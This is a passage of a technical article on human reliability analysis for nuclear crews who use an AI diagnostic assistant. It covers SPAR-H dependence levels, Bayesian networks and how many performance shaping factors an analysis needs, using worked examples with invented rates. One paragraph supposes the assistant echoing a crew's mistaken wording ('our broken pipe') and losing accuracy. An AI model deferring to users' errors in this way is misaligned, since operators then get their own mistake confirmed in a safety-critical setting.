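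An analyst could also put two human failure events in the risk model, one for failure after correct advice and one after wrong advice. This takes more work, but each event can have its own consequences and its own chance of recovery. A crew that rejects a correct diagnosis may only lose time, while one that accepts a wrong diagnosis may shut off equipment it needs. The risk model can also include a failed pressure sensor as a cause of both the assistant's mistake and the crew's.

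A Bayesian network could also represent the interaction, with a failure probability for each combination of accuracy, explanation and training. With the same numbers, it gives the same HEP as the conditional multipliers. Separate failure events with conditional multipliers are probably enough for a single decision, but a network becomes more useful when one decision affects the next.

### When an earlier mistake affects the response to advice

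SPAR-H has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. If a task's HEP is 0.01 on its own, its HEP after an earlier failure is 0.01 at zero dependence, about 0.06, 0.15 and 0.5 at the three levels in between, and 1 at complete dependence.

Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, explain that one failure can lead to another when operators misunderstand what is happening and carry that misunderstanding into the next task. New information can break this dependence if it changes their minds, and "the source of the information does not matter". By this reasoning, the source could be an AI assistant, but the dependence remains if the operators explain its advice away.

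The Nuclear AI Wiki argues that SPAR-H's levels can't represent this three-way dependence. The earlier action, the recommendation and the response each have two possibilities, which makes eight combinations. The wiki calls the problem "a fundamental limitation, not a simple parameter adjustment" and warns that simplifying assumptions may understate the risk.

The following example covers the four combinations in which a crew has already mistaken a ruptured tube for a broken pipe. The next task has an HEP of 0.01 by itself, and high dependence raises it to 0.505. The assistant identifies the ruptured tube 90% of the time and otherwise repeats the crew's mistake. The crew accepts the correction 40% of the time and the repeated mistake 90% of the time. All these rates, and the dependence level chosen for each combination, are invented.

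| Advice | Response | Probability | Dependence | HEP | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ruptured tube | accepts | 0.36 | zero | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| ruptured tube | rejects | 0.54 | high | 0.505 | 0.273 |
| broken pipe | accepts | 0.09 | complete | 1 | 0.090 |
| broken pipe | rejects | 0.01 | low | 0.06 | 0.001 |

The total HEP is about 0.37, compared with 0.505 without the assistant. This average combines HEPs of about 0.31 when the assistant is right and 0.91 when it is wrong.

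The example uses only SPAR-H's existing levels, so the wiki is right that something structural has to change. But that change can be made in the event tree. Whaley and Kelly allow analysts to depart from SPAR-H's table of dependence levels if they can justify the departure. Whaley and Kelly also warn that a plant's standard risk model probably lacks the information needed to judge what the operators believe.

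Their warning about double counting applies here too. Conditions such as poor training can make several tasks harder at once, and an analyst may already have rated them for each task. If the analyst has already raised the HEP for both the diagnosis and the next action because the assistant is opaque, a dependence adjustment for the same reason would count that opacity again.

The example assumes the assistant's accuracy does not depend on the crew's mistake. But a crew that asks about "our broken pipe" may lead the assistant to agree with their mistake. If this lowered its accuracy from 90% to 70%, the total HEP would rise to about 0.49, and the assistant would be almost no help.

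### How a Bayesian network could represent dependence

A Bayesian network can include this influence. Its nodes would be a failed sensor, the crew's earlier diagnosis, the assistant's recommendation, the crew's response and the next action. Arrows from the sensor to the diagnosis and the recommendation would show that bad data can make both wrong. An arrow from the diagnosis to the recommendation would represent the effect of how the crew words its question. The response would depend on the diagnosis and the recommendation, and the next action would depend on those two and the response. The analyst would need eight probabilities of failure for the next action, one for each of the wiki's combinations.

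*Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) shows how such a calculation works, though not for AI advice. It gives three reasons why human failures may be linked. The event tree may require a later action only after a particular earlier outcome. Two actions may share a cause, such as a confusing procedure. Or an early failure may change the conditions for a later action, for instance by raising stress.

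In Cheng and colleagues' worked example, operators have to follow a procedure after a power failure and then open relief valves by hand. Stress and poor teamwork can affect both tasks, so successful communication during the first is slight evidence that neither problem is present. This evidence lowers the calculated probability of poor teamwork from 0.438 to 0.430 and that of high stress from 0.333 to 0.323. The HEP for operating the wrong component then falls by about 2%, from 0.0004566 to 0.0004468.

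Cheng and colleagues mistakenly divide by 1 in this calculation. Bayes' theorem requires dividing by the overall probability of successful communication, which is 0.987 with their numbers. The corrected probabilities are 0.436 for poor teamwork and 0.327 for high stress, so the reduction in the HEP should be smaller than 2%.

A communication failure would be much stronger evidence. With the same inputs, it would raise the probability of poor teamwork to 0.60 and of high stress to 0.79. An analyst could apply the same reasoning to an assistant: a wrong recommendation makes it more likely that a sensor has failed, and therefore that the crew's own diagnosis is wrong. An analyst can't draw that inference from a fixed dependence level, but the network requires probabilities that nobody has measured for crews with AI assistants.

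### How many factors an analysis needs

The number of factors in HRA methods was controversial long before generative AI. In *How Many Performance Shaping Factors are Necessary for Human Reliability Analysis?*, Boring (2010) found methods with anywhere from one factor to more than 50. SPAR-H began with six and now has eight. Boring discusses William Galyean's proposal to use only three: the individual, the organization and the environment. Galyean argued that such broad factors could avoid overlap and therefore double counting.

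Boring found some support for this concern. In SPAR-H ratings of 651 subtasks from 82 incident reports, stress and available time correlated at 0.67 for diagnosis. Experience/training and work processes correlated at 0.55. Boring treats these data as an example because the reports often contained little information about human performance.

Two factors can be correlated because they are the same thing under different names or because one affects the other, as when lack of time causes stress. Groth (2009), in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, tried to separate these explanations by building a set of factors whose definitions overlap less, so that the remaining correlations would reflect real links. AI factors would need the same separation, since an opaque interface could lower an operator's trust without being the same thing as low trust.

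A longer list of factors can make an HEP look more precise without making it more accurate. Boring argues that a detailed set of factors is no better than a rough screening value unless its numbers have a solid basis in data. To show how one factor can be divided, Boring splits the interface factor into nine usability principles and, only as a proof of concept, gives each a multiplier of 10 for "poor". If an analyst rated all nine as poor and multiplied them, the combined multiplier would be one billion.

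Leaving a factor out can also hide a real difference. In the explanation example, two assistants with 95% accuracy have HEPs of 0.020 and 0.025 because one writes more persuasive explanations. A model without explanation quality would give both the same HEP. Engineers using it would also see no reason to change the explanations, although this might be cheaper than raising accuracy. Boring similarly argues that knowing a new control room worsens the operators' "environment" doesn't help anyone improve the room's design.

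Both arguments can be right because they concern different parts of an HRA. A long list helps an analyst find what could go wrong, while a calculation should include only the differences that data support. The developers Baweja and colleagues interviewed generally thought that only a few factors significantly affect any given action. Groth's set is a hierarchy that analysts can expand or collapse for different purposes. For AI advice, they could consider explanations, transparency, literacy and trust separately when examining a scenario, then combine them into e₁ and e₂ when calculating the HEP.

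### Whether accuracy and automation bias dominate the uncertainty

According to the Nuclear AI Wiki's *PSA Integration* page, a preliminary analysis found that AI reliability and automation bias dominate the uncertainty in risk results. The page gives no range for either and does not identify the plant model or the other inputs. Without these details the claim can't be checked, because an input can dominate simply by having the widest range.

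An illustrative calculation can at least show when the claim would be true. It starts from the earlier assumptions that the advice is 95% accurate, crews accept 29% of wrong advice, and right advice halves the crew's unaided HEP. The table shows the HEPs that result from changing one input at a time, for an easy task (unaided HEP of 0.01) and a hard one (unaided HEP of 0.1).

| Input and range | Easy task | Hard task |
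|---|---|---|
| accuracy, 99% to 90% | 0.008 to 0.034 | 0.053 to 0.081 |
| acceptance of wrong advice, 10% to 50% | 0.010 to 0.030 | 0.057 to 0.075 |
| HEP after right advice, from a quarter of the unaided HEP to all of it | 0.017 to 0.024 | 0.042 to 0.113 |

The wiki's claim holds for the easy task. For the hard task, the HEP after right advice matters most, because crews often fail even when the assistant is right. Which factor matters most also depends on the ranges used. If tests had narrowed the assistant's accuracy to between 94% and 96%, the HEP for the easy task would vary only from 0.017 to 0.023, and accuracy would matter slightly less than the HEP after right advice.

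Changing one input at a time also misses the worst case. The earlier pessimistic case, with 90% accuracy and failure after half of all wrong advice, had an HEP of about 0.055. This is well above the highest value for the easy task when only one input changes. The inputs interact, as the wiki describes, because automation bias does more harm when there is more wrong advice to accept.

A large change in an HEP may still have little effect on the plant's overall risk. Suppose a fall in the assistant's accuracy from 95% to 90% raises the HEP for the easy task by about 75%. If failure at that task contributes to 2% of the plant's core damage frequency, the total rises by only 1.5%, but if it contributes to half, the total rises by about 37%. Whether the wiki's claim about overall risk holds therefore depends on the plant and the accident sequence as well as the assistant.
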